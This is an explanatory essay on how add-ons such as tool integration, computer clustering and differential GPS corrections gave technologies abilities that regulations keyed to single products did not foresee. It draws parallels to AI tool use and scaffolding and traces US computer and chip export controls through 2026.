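# Historical cases of capability gains from tool integration outpacing regulation

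## How add-ons give a technology powers its rules did not foresee

Technologies often gain important abilities after they go on sale because someone connects them to something else, and the product itself may not change at all. A laboratory can wire several small computers together to get the performance of a much larger one, and a patient can link an insulin pump to a glucose sensor through a home-made program. Engineers call this integration, and most of it is harmless and useful. It becomes a problem for governments when a rule covers the original product, but the combination can do something the rule was meant to prevent or supervise. Such gaps have opened in export control, telephone regulation, medicine, aviation and firearms law. They have drawn new attention because artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain abilities in much the same way, when developers connect a finished system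 to a search engine or let it run other programs.

A hypothetical town requires registration and insurance for any vehicle sold with a motor. Bicycles have no motor, so shops sell them freely. Then a company starts selling a kit with a battery, a throttle and a replacement wheel that has a motor in the hub. A rider can fit the kit in an afternoon and then travel at 45 kilometres an hour on a machine that still counts as a bicycle under the town's rule.

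The bicycle is the base technology, the product as first sold. The kit is an add-on, which is a device, program, connection or service that someone joins to the base later without redesigning its core. A regulatory trigger is the fact that makes a rule apply, in this case the sale of a vehicle with a motor. The bicycle shop sells no motor and the kit company sells no vehicle, so the rule applies to neither sale. If the town had chosen a top speed instead, the trigger would have been a threshold, a number above which a rule applies.

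Once the town notices the converted bicycles, it has to choose a control point, the place where a rule or safeguard acts. It could regulate the base technology by requiring frames that accept no motorised wheel, but that would burden every cyclist for the sake of a few. It could license the kits. It could regulate the user by requiring a permit to ride a converted bicycle, or protect the target by putting barriers on the footpath beside the school. Electronic products often have another possible control point, the interface, which is the connection through which two products exchange signals, data or commands. Regulatory lag is the time between the first known use of a combination and the first binding response aimed at it. If the first converted bicycle appears in spring 2020 and the council passes an ordinance in spring 2024, the lag is four years, regardless of any warnings and hearings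 in between.

The town's original rule was sensible. When the council wrote it, motors came inside vehicles, so counting motor vehicle sales was an easy and fairly accurate way to find the dangerous ones. The kit let people add a motor separately, so counting those sales was no longer a reliable way to find dangerous vehicles.

### Why combinations outrun planning

The council would have had difficulty listing in advance everything that anyone might attach to a bicycle, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of components. A set of *n* components contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct pairs, since each component can pair with *n* − 1 others and multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice. Ten components allow 45 pairs and twenty allow 190, so doubling the components roughly quadruples the pairs. A twenty-first component adds twenty more pairs. Inventors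 can also combine more than two components. If any group of two or more counts, ten components allow 1,013 groups and twenty allow 1,048,555.

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) built a theory of economic growth on this kind of counting. He treated new ideas as old ones in new configurations, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes how two existing ideas, with enough research spending and some luck, produce a new one. Weitzman's example was Thomas Edison, who combined thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb to find a filament that worked.

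Each success joins the pool of components, which increases the number of possible pairs. Suppose that one pair in nine yields a usable new component. Ten components then give 45 pairs and five new components, and the resulting fifteen give 105 pairs. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in generating new ideas than in processing the abundance of possible ones into usable form. People who approve products face a similar bottleneck. An agency that reviews twenty components one by one has twenty files to read. It would have 190 if it reviewed every pair, while an outsider needs to find only one pair that the agency missed.

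That comparison overstates the agency's task, because most combinations are useless and need no rules. How much this reduces the task depends on how the useful combinations arise, and the work of the economist W. Brian Arthur is more informative about this than the formula.

Arthur holds that every new technology comes from a combination of existing ones. His main example in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?* is the triode, a vacuum tube to which the inventor Lee de Forest had added a third electrode in the hope of amplifying weak radio signals. The triode did not amplify them on its own, but in 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, combined it with other circuit parts to make a working amplifier. A slightly different arrangement of coils, capacitors and resistors produced an oscillator, which generates pure radio waves and led to modern transmitters and broadcasting.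 In another circuit the same tube worked as a switch, and engineers used such switches to build logic circuits and then early computers. This sequence took about four decades, and an official could not have learned about the later use in computing by examining a triode in 1912.

Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak simulated such a process from the beginning in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004). Their program started with a single circuit, a NAND gate, whose output is false only when both of its inputs are true. At each step it randomly wired together two to twelve circuits from its stock and compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding or comparing numbers. If the new circuit performed one of these functions better than its predecessor, or with fewer components, the program added it to the stock for use in later steps.

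Most random wirings met no need. But when the researchers kept only the needs related to addition, within 64,000 steps the program produced a circuit that correctly adds two eight-bit numbers. Blind luck cannot explain this, because such a circuit has sixteen inputs, and so 65,536 possible input patterns, with nine outputs for each. That allows more than 10<sup>177,554</sup> possible behaviours, only one of which is correct. The program succeeded by building on simpler circuits that were useful in themselves. When the researchers removed one intermediate goal, a full adder, which sums two bits and a carry, the program failed to find even a two-bit adder in a million steps.

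The timing was uneven too. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur describes long stretches in which little happened, until a key circuit suddenly appeared and was quickly used in others. A full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, with adders for two, three and four bits soon after. If real technologies behave at all like this, regulators can infer little about the next decade from a quiet one. A very small number of components also went into a large share of the later inventions, so regulators could cover a good deal by watching those few, if they could identify them early.

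The experiment is limited as evidence about real invention because logic circuits connect to one another easily, the researchers chose the list of needs, and, as Arthur and Polak concede, inventors today rarely combine parts at random. The simulation makes the general pattern believable, with many failed combinations, a few components that lead to many others, and sudden clusters of inventions. But it gives no rate that could be applied to drones or software.

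### Generativity

Some products lend themselves to combination far more than others. In *The Generative Internet*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2006) calls this quality generativity, which he defines as a technology's overall capacity to produce "unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". He was writing about personal computers and the internet, but he explains its four elements mostly with household objects.

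Leverage is the extent to which a thing makes difficult jobs easier. A sharp knife has more leverage than a blunt one, and a sharp Swiss Army knife has still more because it helps with more jobs. Adaptability includes both the range of uses a thing has without modification and how readily people can modify it for others. A plowshare can help plant many kinds of seed but is good for little else, whereas paper bought for writing can also wrap fish. Ease of mastery depends on how much skill people need to adopt and adapt the thing. Few people can fly an airplane or safely alter one, but a small child can fold a paper airplane. Accessibility is how readily people can get a technology and the knowledge required to use it. High prices, taxes, regulation and secrecy all reduce accessibility. Zittrain puts paper and plowshares near the top of this scale, airplanes near the bottom, and cars in the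 middle, because a car is expensive and the government can take away the right to drive it.

A technology needs a fair amount of all four of Zittrain's qualities before outsiders will do much with it. Airplanes have enormous leverage, but very few people rebuild them in a garage. The bicycle in the imaginary town does less, but it is cheap, its fittings are standard, and a beginner with a spanner can change a wheel. Zittrain counts regulation among the barriers to access, so a government can make a technology less generative by regulating it, but it will then lose harmless uses along with harmful ones.

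The personal computer scores high on every element because it separates hardware from software. A programmable coffeemaker's instructions are fixed at the factory, but a personal computer accepts new instructions after it is sold, whether from the manufacturer, the buyer or a stranger. Zittrain argues that this variety of authors matters because companies are poor at guessing which programs people will want. Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010) quote an example from Zittrain's later book on the subject in their review, *Dr. Generative*. An outside developer made VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, and Apple did not know it was on the market when the company noticed sales of its Apple II computer soaring. A government office had little chance of planning for a use that the manufacturer itself had missed. The same openness admits malicious programs, such as the Morris worm, which copied itself across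 the early internet in 1988.

Grimmelmann and Ohm accept Zittrain's theory but object that he sorts systems too neatly into generative and sterile ones. The Apple II succeeded in part because it came preassembled, while many earlier personal computers came as a bag of parts. Preassembly left buyers less free to rearrange the hardware but let many more people experiment with software. The iPhone, Zittrain's example of a sealed appliance, soon had an App Store with three billion downloads. Grimmelmann and Ohm recommend judging the whole system, across its layers and over time, instead of each component. Their advice suggests that if a regulator closes one interface, tinkerers may simply move to another layer of the same product.

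### Acting too early or too late

Waiting to see what people do with a technology can also make it harder to control. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge called this problem the dilemma of control. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

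Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908, its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were obvious, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things as well. He therefore advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and undone at little cost. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identifies a problem with this advice. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and early on nobody can estimate how much is worth spending, for the same reason that nobody can foresee the harms. Croy's solution is to argue that ignorance is always a matter of degree. An electric car in 1990 was also a new product, yet people could forecast its effects far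 better than anyone could have forecast those of the automobile in 1908.

Add-ons partly ease the dilemma for the regulator, because an add-on may be new even when the base technology is old and entrenched. Our town cannot recall a hundred thousand bicycles, but when it hears of the first motor kits there may be only fifty of them, from one seller. The town has, in effect, a second early period, and Croy's point suggests that it will not be totally ignorant during it, because bicycles and motors are both familiar. But this second period applies only to the add-on, since the frame and the wheel mount can no longer be recalled. It may last only days if the add-on is a computer program that anyone can copy for free.

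*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes a pacing problem, in which science and technology have accelerated while the legislatures, agencies and courts that oversee them have become slower. Andrew Askland's introduction observes that regulations often address a technology as it was at one moment, even as it changes in ways their concepts do not fit. In one of Marchant's examples, the US Congress tied a set of air-quality compliance requirements to the ozone standard without allowing for changes in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise it periodically. Braden Allenby's chapter comes closest to the subject of add-ons. He argues that new fields such as biotechnology and robotics are each powerful alone, but the greater difficulty is that they combine in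 unexpected ways that fall outside any single domain.

Not all legal scholars accept this diagnosis, and it explains only part of the problem with add-ons. The town's rule would have failed even if the council had met daily and counted motor-vehicle sales perfectly, because the count did not include the kits. Quicker procedures can address gaps caused by slowness, but gaps caused by measuring the wrong thing require a new trigger or control point.

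### The same parts in an AI system

In AI, the base technology is usually a model, a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers by adjusting them against large amounts of data. A language model typically begins by learning to predict the next word or piece of a word. Tool use lets the model call an outside program, such as a calculator or a search engine, and use the result. Scaffolding is software around the model that plans steps, calls tools, keeps notes and feeds results back to the model.

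Tools and scaffolding are add-ons, like the motor kit, because they do not have to alter the numbers that training produced in the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools she has available. As tools improve, the combined system can improve too, even if the model hardly changes. The paper counts tool use among "post-deployment enhancements", which are changes to a model after its release that can raise its abilities in ways nobody accounted for beforehand. Its list also includes fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised data. Fine-tuning does alter the numbers, so it is a borderline case of an add-on.

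### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to cases as different as a spreadsheet and a rifle part: what the base technology was, what people added to it, what the rule in force measured, how long the regulatory lag was, and what the response achieved. In the town's case, the base technology was a bicycle, the addition was a motorised wheel, the rule measured sales of motor vehicles, and the lag was four years. What the response achieved would depend on, for instance, whether riders registered their kits after the ordinance or began ordering them from sellers elsewhere.

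Lag is counted from the first known use, so it is understated if earlier users left no record. The end date depends on what counts as binding. A statute, a court order or a licence condition does, but an agency's public warning does not. A long lag is not always a failure. Given Collingridge's dilemma, a council that waits four years may at least learn whether the kits injure anyone, while one that acts within a month may regulate the wrong component. What a response achieved should be judged against what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. The available evidence is usually indirect, such as sales, accidents or prosecutions before and after the change, and other things will have changed in the same years.

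## Linking small computers to exceed an export limit set for single machines

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers because foreign governments could use them to develop weapons. A country that has already tested nuclear weapons can simulate further explosions on a fast computer, so it needs fewer tests and can hide its progress more easily. But meteorologists use the same kind of computer to forecast the weather, and a complete ban would have cost American manufacturers many harmless sales. The Commerce Department therefore required a licence only for exporting any single computer above a set speed. A buyer could get around this limit by ordering several slower computers, which needed no licence, and connecting them.

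### A limit for each machine

In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Engineers calculated this figure from a machine's design without running a program on it, so it gave the hardware's maximum speed, which might be well above its speed on a particular job. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the licensing limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994.

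In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, which included Canada, Japan and Western Europe. Tier 2 included South America, much of Southeast Asia and several former Eastern bloc countries, and had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exports to these countries needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for a military buyer and above 7,000 for a civilian one. The government refused nearly all exports to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

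The 7,000 figure came from a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. Its researchers concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide and too costly to control, and that the same would be true of 7,000 MTOPS machines by 1997. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were beyond control. It also criticised the researchers for not assessing what countries such as China could do with the machines, although the government had asked them to. The study's lead author replied that officials had too little data. The GAO's own analysis suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

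The Stanford researchers warned that buyers could add processors to a machine after delivery, or link many machines into a cluster, and that both practices would weaken the controls. GAO asked government agencies whether any country had illegally upgraded an exported computer, and the agencies produced no evidence of it.

Over the next six years, two administrations repeatedly raised the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. From August 2000, the same limit applied to military buyers.

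| Date of rule or announcement | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials raised the export limit mainly to keep it above the performance of ordinary computers. In August 2000, for example, they set it at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months.

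### How a cluster works

A cluster is a group of computers that work together on one problem. To build one, a laboratory buys ordinary computers and connects them to a switch, a device that passes data between them. It then installs software that lets programs on different computers exchange data. By 2000 some of this software was free on the internet.

A programmer still has to divide the problem among the computers. In a weather forecast, each computer might take one region of the map and calculate its next ten minutes of weather. Weather moves between regions, so each computer has to send its neighbours the values along its borders before any of them can start on the following ten minutes. They repeat this until the forecast is finished, and one computer assembles the whole map.

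In this case, ordinary computers are the base technology, and the network and software that link them are the add-on. If a laboratory in a tier 3 country buys eight computers rated at 3,500 MTOPS each, a typical figure for the fastest mass-market processors of August 2000, their ratings add up to 28,000 MTOPS, exactly the limit announced that month. Twenty would add up to 70,000. Unless the buyer is on a government blacklist, the exporter needs no licence for any of these computers, because the limit applies to each one separately.

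The laboratory cannot use all 70,000, however, because some steps in a calculation have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest speed-up that sharing can achieve. If *p* is the fraction of the work that a programmer can divide among *n* computers, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If a job takes one computer 100 hours and 95 of those hours can be divided among machines, twenty computers finish the divisible part in 95/20 = 4.75 hours. The other 5 hours take as long as before, so the whole job takes 9.75 hours and the cluster is about 10.3 times as fast as one computer. That corresponds to roughly 36,000 MTOPS, about half the nominal total but still well above the limit.

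The result depends heavily on *p*:

| Divisible share of the work | Speed-up with 20 computers | Equivalent rating (MTOPS) | Ceiling with any number of computers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16.8 | 58,800 | 350,000 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 35,900 | 70,000 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 14,600 | 17,500 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 6,700 | 7,000 |

If only 80% of a job can be split among computers, no number of 3,500-MTOPS machines will do it as fast as a single processor rated at 28,000 MTOPS. A limit on single machines can therefore still constrain such jobs, even when everyone knows how to build a cluster.

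Amdahl's law also leaves out the time computers spend communicating. If the twenty computers in the example need another four hours to exchange border values, the job takes 13.75 hours and the cluster performs like a machine of about 25,000 MTOPS, which is below the limit. A faster network would recover much of that loss. The comparison slightly understates the relative performance of clusters, because many single computers near the limit also had several processors and had to divide work among them. Their main advantage over clusters was that data had a shorter and faster path between processors.

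### The audit of December 2000

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because it dealt with individual machines. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department had reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new tier 3 limit, from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, confirmed this in February 2000. The GAO report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that a committee of the House of Representatives had also found users in China combining lower-end machines.

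The 70,000 figure probably overstates useful speed. GAO itself cautioned against multiplying one computer's rating by the number of computers, because the product leaves out the time needed to distribute tasks and exchange intermediate results. But clustering was still good value for a buyer who could not get an export licence. Livermore estimated that it added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers, and that the resulting cluster could perform up to a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines.

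By law, the president had to justify each increase in the limit to Congress by describing the computers available abroad, all potential military uses at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The August 2000 justification covered 22 of 172 known military uses. It discussed clustering in general terms but did not mention that clusters had already passed the proposed limit.

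Commerce's advisers had studied three replacements for MTOPS. Counting the processors in a computer would have been simpler, but the industry could not agree on what a processor was. Measuring power consumption in relation to speed and the size of the box could have given two equally fast computers different scores because one had a larger case. Timing each computer on a standard test called Linpack would have produced a result that depended on the operating system, which an exporter might not know. None of the three would have solved the problem of clustering, since the buyer would still have linked the computers after export.

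The auditors also collected ideas for changing the controls. One was to restrict the switches and interface cards that connect a cluster. Officials and manufacturers told GAO that this would be extremely difficult because companies around the world already made such equipment cheaply, and only some of the most advanced products were still controllable. Another idea was to rate a computer by the speed it would reach with all its empty processor slots filled. That would have accounted for upgrades to a single machine, but a customer could still have connected several machines. Livermore's analysts suggested raising the limit to whatever speed clusters could achieve, which would at least have ended the inconsistency between single machines and clusters.

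Officials at Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, said that the expertise to build clusters existed worldwide, but that a cluster was harder to run than to build. A working computer centre has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move their data between processors, disks and archives. Manufacturers of large computers supplied software for this, but the staff of a home-made cluster had to do it by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this might be less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap.

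Two years later, the same auditors relied much more on these difficulties. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) objected to raising the export limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The government had predicted that ten companies would be selling 32-processor servers of about that speed in early 2002, but the auditors found only one making them. They added that some countries of concern had struggled to build clusters and could now buy ready-made machines instead. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone machine. The State Department replied that clustering had nonetheless made effective control impossible.

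Amdahl's law partly reconciles the two departments' views. The State Department's view fits jobs that divide well among machines, and the Defense Department's fits those that do not. To choose a limit, Congress would have needed to know how many military calculations were of each kind, but the audit does not record that either department showed this.

### Giving up on what clusters could do

In April 2006 Commerce replaced MTOPS with a new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance. The follow-up notes to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) trace it to a panel of government and industry experts who met in 2004. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls, explained the change in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Its main objection was that MTOPS rated cheap machines built from mass-market processors as highly as vector computers,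 which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once and were more valuable for some weapons work.

Under the new formula, an exporter multiplies a computer's peak rate of high-precision arithmetic, measured in teraflops (trillions of operations per second), by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector computer reached it at a peak of about 0.83 teraflops and other computers reached it at 2.5.

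The bureau chose that level partly because Chinese clusters already appeared on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. In effect, it stopped trying to control speeds that China could reach with clusters and concentrated on machines that clusters could not easily replace. Officials had also considered performance measures that included the speed of the connections between processors, but rejected them because they were hard to define or would have required manufacturers to hand over more confidential data.

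The regulatory lag was almost seven years, counting from the committee's report of May 1999. The true lag was longer, since people had built those clusters before then. The response spared exporters from seeking licences for computers whose capacity China could already match by clustering smaller ones, but it did not stop anyone from doing so.

### Limiting the link between chips

Connection speed returned to the rules sixteen years later. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and these chips must constantly exchange results. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) placed new restrictions on advanced chips, computers that contained them, and transactions involving parts for supercomputers. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the new chip category covered only chips that could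 exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. By controlling chips based on their interface speed, the rule also limited how useful an exported chip could be in a cluster.

A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both bandwidth and processing power, although Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, list the two limits as alternatives. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the rule by reducing a chip's bandwidth and leaving its processing power unchanged. Gupta and Reddie point out that the limits almost exactly matched the performance of the A100, a leading chip from the American company Nvidia.

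Nvidia twice sold China a version of an existing chip with a slower link, first the A800, based on the A100, and then the H800, based on the newer H100. The H100 could exchange about 900 gigabytes per second and the H800 about 400, though for most AI work each H800 calculated as fast as an H100. In the earlier example, a link 2.25 times slower would lengthen the four hours of communication to nine, and the whole job from 13.75 hours to 18.75. A customer can reduce the delay by buying more chips or rewriting the program so that the chips calculate while they wait for data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800s.

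Gupta and Reddie found a different weakness in the limits when they calculated that a chip from the American company Cerebras fell below them, although it could compete with Nvidia's chips on some image-recognition work. Cerebras made the chip from an entire silicon wafer, with hundreds of thousands of processing cores and a large memory. When all the data fits on one chip, the speed of the link to the next chip hardly matters.

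The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the first rule's bandwidth condition, which brought the H800 under control because of its processing power alone. The revision also introduced a measure of processing power per unit of chip area. Without it, a buyer could have linked several small chips in place of one controlled chip, much as laboratories had linked whole computers in the 1990s. The lag this time was only about a year, probably because Nvidia sold the new chips openly and the bureau was already watching the market closely.

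### Counting the linked machines

American policy has since loosened in some respects and tightened in others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended a presumption that the government would refuse licences for certain chips to China and introduced case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register notice caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that American customers receive. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described mid-2026 guidance under which exporters still needed licences to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

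These rules covered the delivery of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in a data centre abroad without any chip going to China or to a Chinese buyer. The add-on here was a network connection to someone else's cluster. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported in November that a new rule would close this loophole.

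The BIS interim final rule on remote GPU access took effect on November 19, 2026, and applies to combined capacity. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold equals 2,500 chips at the 2022 limit of 4,800 units each. Training-compute thresholds in AI policy, by contrast, are based on the number of operations used to train one model.

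Officials add up capacity within a single data centre and across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The rule also covers a data centre that changes its customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Combined computing power is much closer to the capability that worried officials in the 1990s than each machine's rating was. Limiting it also requires far more information, because an exporter has to know about the operator's other sites and who owns its customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether officials might add up the sites' computing power, and whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers. A customer might try to stay under the threshold by renting from two unconnected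 operators, but slow communication between them would make it harder to use both for one job.

### Whether the controls were worth having

In his essay *H200*, James Lewis argues that American export controls have mostly backfired. He says that buyers evaded the MTOPS limit by combining slower chips, and that officials had to keep raising it as chips improved. In his view, the controls also encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, which he now ranks third in the world by production. He says American firms similarly lost sales in machine tools, satellites, encryption and drones, while foreign competitors grew. Lewis concedes that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but he thinks the effect is too small to justify the damage.

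The use of clustering to evade export limits is well documented, which supports Lewis's first point. His claim about the Chinese chip industry is harder to assess because China had other reasons to want such an industry, and he does not compare chips with a technology that the United States left uncontrolled. He also set out to list failures, so his examples cannot show how often controls fail.

The direct commercial cost of the computer controls seems to have been modest by the early 2000s. GAO reported that Commerce received 16 licence applications in 2001 for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one. McLoughlin and Fergusson put American exports of computers and components to China in 2004 at $780 million, about 3% of such exports worldwide. These figures exclude any customers who bought elsewhere to avoid the paperwork, the loss that concerns Lewis most.

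The controls did impose costs on laboratories that could not get a licence, which had to pay for a network, adapt their programs and hire people to keep the cluster running. Whether this delayed anything important depended on the calculation. A 2001 Energy Department report, cited by GAO, concluded that an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers. Twenty computers of 3,500 MTOPS would reach that level even if only 70% of the work were divisible, ignoring time lost to communication between them. For calculations of that kind, a limit of 28,000 MTOPS on single machines was probably only a minor obstacle to a competent laboratory.

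The argument that export limits cause delay is stronger when the work is hard to split among computers or the parts are scarce. Industry experts told the auditors in 2000 that the world market for traditional supercomputers, which could handle problems unsuited to clusters, was about 300 machines a year, few enough for officials to track. Advanced AI chips sell in far greater numbers, but very few companies can make them, whereas anyone in 2000 could buy the personal computers and network cards for a cluster. A Chinese company that links weaker chips still has to obtain thousands of them, so a limit on supply can slow the company even though a limit on each chip's speed may not.

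## Correcting GPS signals that had been deliberately blurred

The US Department of Defense built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces, and anyone with a receiver can use it for free. Export licensing can keep a computer from a foreign buyer, but it can't block a signal that reaches everyone beneath a satellite. In 1990 the department began deliberately degrading the civilian signal so that adversaries could not use its full accuracy. Users recovered the accuracy with corrections from a second receiver, much as computer buyers had got around a limit on single machines by linking several.

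### How the military degraded the signal

A GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its position in orbit. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, called the range. The receiver could find its position from three ranges if its clock were perfect. Its cheap clock is inaccurate, so it uses a fourth satellite to work out the clock's error.

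GPS satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for the military and an open one for everyone else. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, reports that the designers expected the military signal to be accurate to about 10 metres and the open one to about 100. Early tests showed a much smaller difference. In the late 1970s, a report for the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres. The Pentagon first chose 500 metres, then announced 100 in 1983.

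The US government limited the accuracy of civilian GPS with Selective Availability, which it switched on in March 1990. The system made the satellites' clocks vary slightly and could also make the satellites broadcast false data about their orbits. Military receivers held a key that let them remove both errors. The government's *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A* explains that the errors varied in a way that kept other users from quickly averaging them out.

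The National Research Council estimated the typical errors in a single range measurement:

| Source of error | With Selective Availability (metres) | Without it (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 0 |
| Upper atmosphere (ionosphere) | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary clock and orbit errors | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Receiver noise | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Lower atmosphere | 0.7 | 0.7 |
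| Combined range error | 25.3 | 8.1 |
| Horizontal accuracy | 101.2 | 32.5 |

Independent errors partly offset one another, so the combined figure is the square root of the sum of their squares. The committee doubled this figure to allow for the satellites' positions in the sky, then doubled it again to get the horizontal distance within which about 95% of readings would fall. The estimate without Selective Availability was cautious, since recent measurements with the feature off had been accurate to within 5 to 10 metres.

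The Pentagon turned the feature off from September 1990 to July 1991, during the war with Iraq, and reduced it again when American troops entered Haiti. According to the National Research Council, it did so because American forces had too few military receivers and many troops relied on the civilian signal.

### How a correction works

An add-on called differential GPS defeated Selective Availability. It needs a reference station, a GPS receiver at a precisely surveyed point. Suppose a station beside a harbour calculates from its known position that a satellite is 21,000,000 metres away, but measures 21,000,032 metres. The station then broadcasts the 32-metre difference as a correction for that satellite.

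A nearby ship is 21,010,000 metres from the same satellite, but its receiver measures 21,010,033 metres, an error of 33 metres. The receiver cannot determine this error on its own, but it receives the correction and subtracts 32 metres, which leaves an error of 1 metre. It does the same for each of the other satellites and then calculates the ship's position from the corrected ranges.

The method works because the two receivers share most of their error. If a satellite's clock is wrong, the error is the same for every receiver using it at that moment. Other errors depend on the receiver's location. False orbit data changes the apparent range by different amounts in different directions, and signals to receivers far apart pass through different parts of the atmosphere. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Differential Global Positioning System (DGPS)* (1999), the Coast Guard's corrections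 could be accurate to half a metre near a station but lost up to a metre of accuracy for every 150 kilometres of distance.

Corrections also go out of date, because the clock error keeps changing. A station can broadcast the error's current rate of change, but that rate changes too, typically by 0.004 metres per second every second. After *t* seconds, the correction is therefore wrong by about

½ × 0.004 × *t*² metres

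With Selective Availability on, a correction would be off by 0.2 metres after 10 seconds, 1.8 metres after 30 seconds and 7.2 metres after a minute. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-1-184* (1998), a technical letter, put the usual delay in receiving a full set of corrections at 2 to 5 seconds, so an ordinary radio link was fast enough. The National Research Council calculated that with Selective Availability off, a correction would take about 22 minutes to be off by 0.2 metres.

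The Pentagon could not defeat the method by making the error larger, because the station would measure and broadcast a larger correction. A faster-changing error would have been harder to correct, but the Pentagon had agreed with the Department of Transportation to limit how fast the error changed, according to the National Academies report.

### The government's own correction services

Some of the most important correction services came from other parts of the American government. In 1989 the Coast Guard, then part of the Department of Transportation, adapted a marine radio beacon at Montauk Point, New York, to transmit corrections. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG DGPS CONOP* dates the country's first continuous public broadcast to 15 August 1990, less than five months after Selective Availability began. According to the same document, the Pentagon had itself asked the Department of Transportation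 to take the lead on civilian GPS, so the Coast Guard was not evading it.

The Coast Guard wanted ships to enter harbours safely, and an accuracy of 100 metres was not good enough. It planned about 50 stations. According to the National Research Council, it expected them to halve the groundings and collisions caused by navigation errors. The network began regular service in January 1996 and reached full capability in March 1999, with an accuracy better than 10 metres. Its stations could also warn ships about a faulty satellite, which might transmit bad data for two to six hours before GPS controllers corrected it.

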